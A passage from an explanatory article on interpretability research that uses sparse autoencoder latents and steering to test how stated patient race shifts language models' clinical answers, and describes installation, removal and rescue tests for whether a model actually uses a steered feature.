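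They then removed every latent related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The difference shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and didn't change in the other three tasks. Removing race latents from five layers at once didn't significantly improve the results. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tasks, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making "yes" more likely for White patients.

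So the stated race affected these answers, but mostly not through the latents that Ahsan and Wallace had identified. They suggest that race may be more spread out in complex tasks and mixed with clinical concepts. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) similarly reports that steering changed credit decisions, but no SAE latents had a clear racial meaning. This is either because the information is spread over many latents or because the SAEs were too small to isolate it.

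### Does the model use what steering changes?

Steering shows that a feature can change a model's output, but not that the model normally uses it. Suppose a latent has values between 0 and 4 on real notes and affects the next layer only when it exceeds 10. Setting it to 20 would change the model's answers, even though no answer to a real note has depended on it.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) found this problem in a published result about Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two models that Ahsan and Wallace studied. One of the model's latents activates on unfamiliar names, and earlier research had found that steering with it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this effect on 400 questions about unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs, where steering raised the share of non-answers from 33% to 79%.

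They then changed the latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but naturally occurring value, near the 95th percentile, changed the share of non-answers by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, which is higher than any they observed naturally, raised the share by 12 points.

Che and Li propose tests that use only natural values. To see how two of them would work for race, suppose a model flags 40% of patients as at risk when their notes say "Black" and 30% when the same notes say "White".

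- **Installation** copies the latent's value from the "Black" version of each note into the "White" version. If the model now flags 31%, the latent has reproduced a tenth of the difference.
- **Removal** copies the value from the "White" version into the "Black" version. If the model now flags 32%, removal has eliminated eight tenths of the difference.

In this example, the model uses the latent, but the latent can't produce much of the difference without other parts of the state. In a third test, called rescue, researchers make an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the latent and the answer. They then restore the latent and measure how much of the original answer comes back.

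| Feature | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for unknown names | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Latent for known names | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 features for singular and plural verbs | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The effects of the two single latents weren't statistically distinguishable from zero. The last row shows that the tests can detect a set of features the model does use. The Llama row is a reason for caution about negative results. Installing the direction reproduced nearly all of the difference, but removing it did almost nothing, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

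By these standards, the belligerence experiment shows that the Black latent can change the answer, but not that it does so when a note describes a Black patient. An α of 0.03 or 0.06 is a realistic change only if the steered value falls within the range that the latent reaches on real notes. A better test would state each patient's race in the same 500 summaries, measure the difference in "yes" answers, and then insert and remove the latent's natural values.

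Some of the patching results are already close to an installation test. The "preeclampsia" vector changed nearly every patient's gender without scaling, while the "Male" vector had to be at least doubled. For race, the unscaled patches at layer 4 worked for Hispanic and Black patients but hardly at all for White patients. The depression experiment used doubled vectors, so its 8.25-point effect is weaker evidence of what the model normally does than the 4.3-point effect of stating the patient's race.
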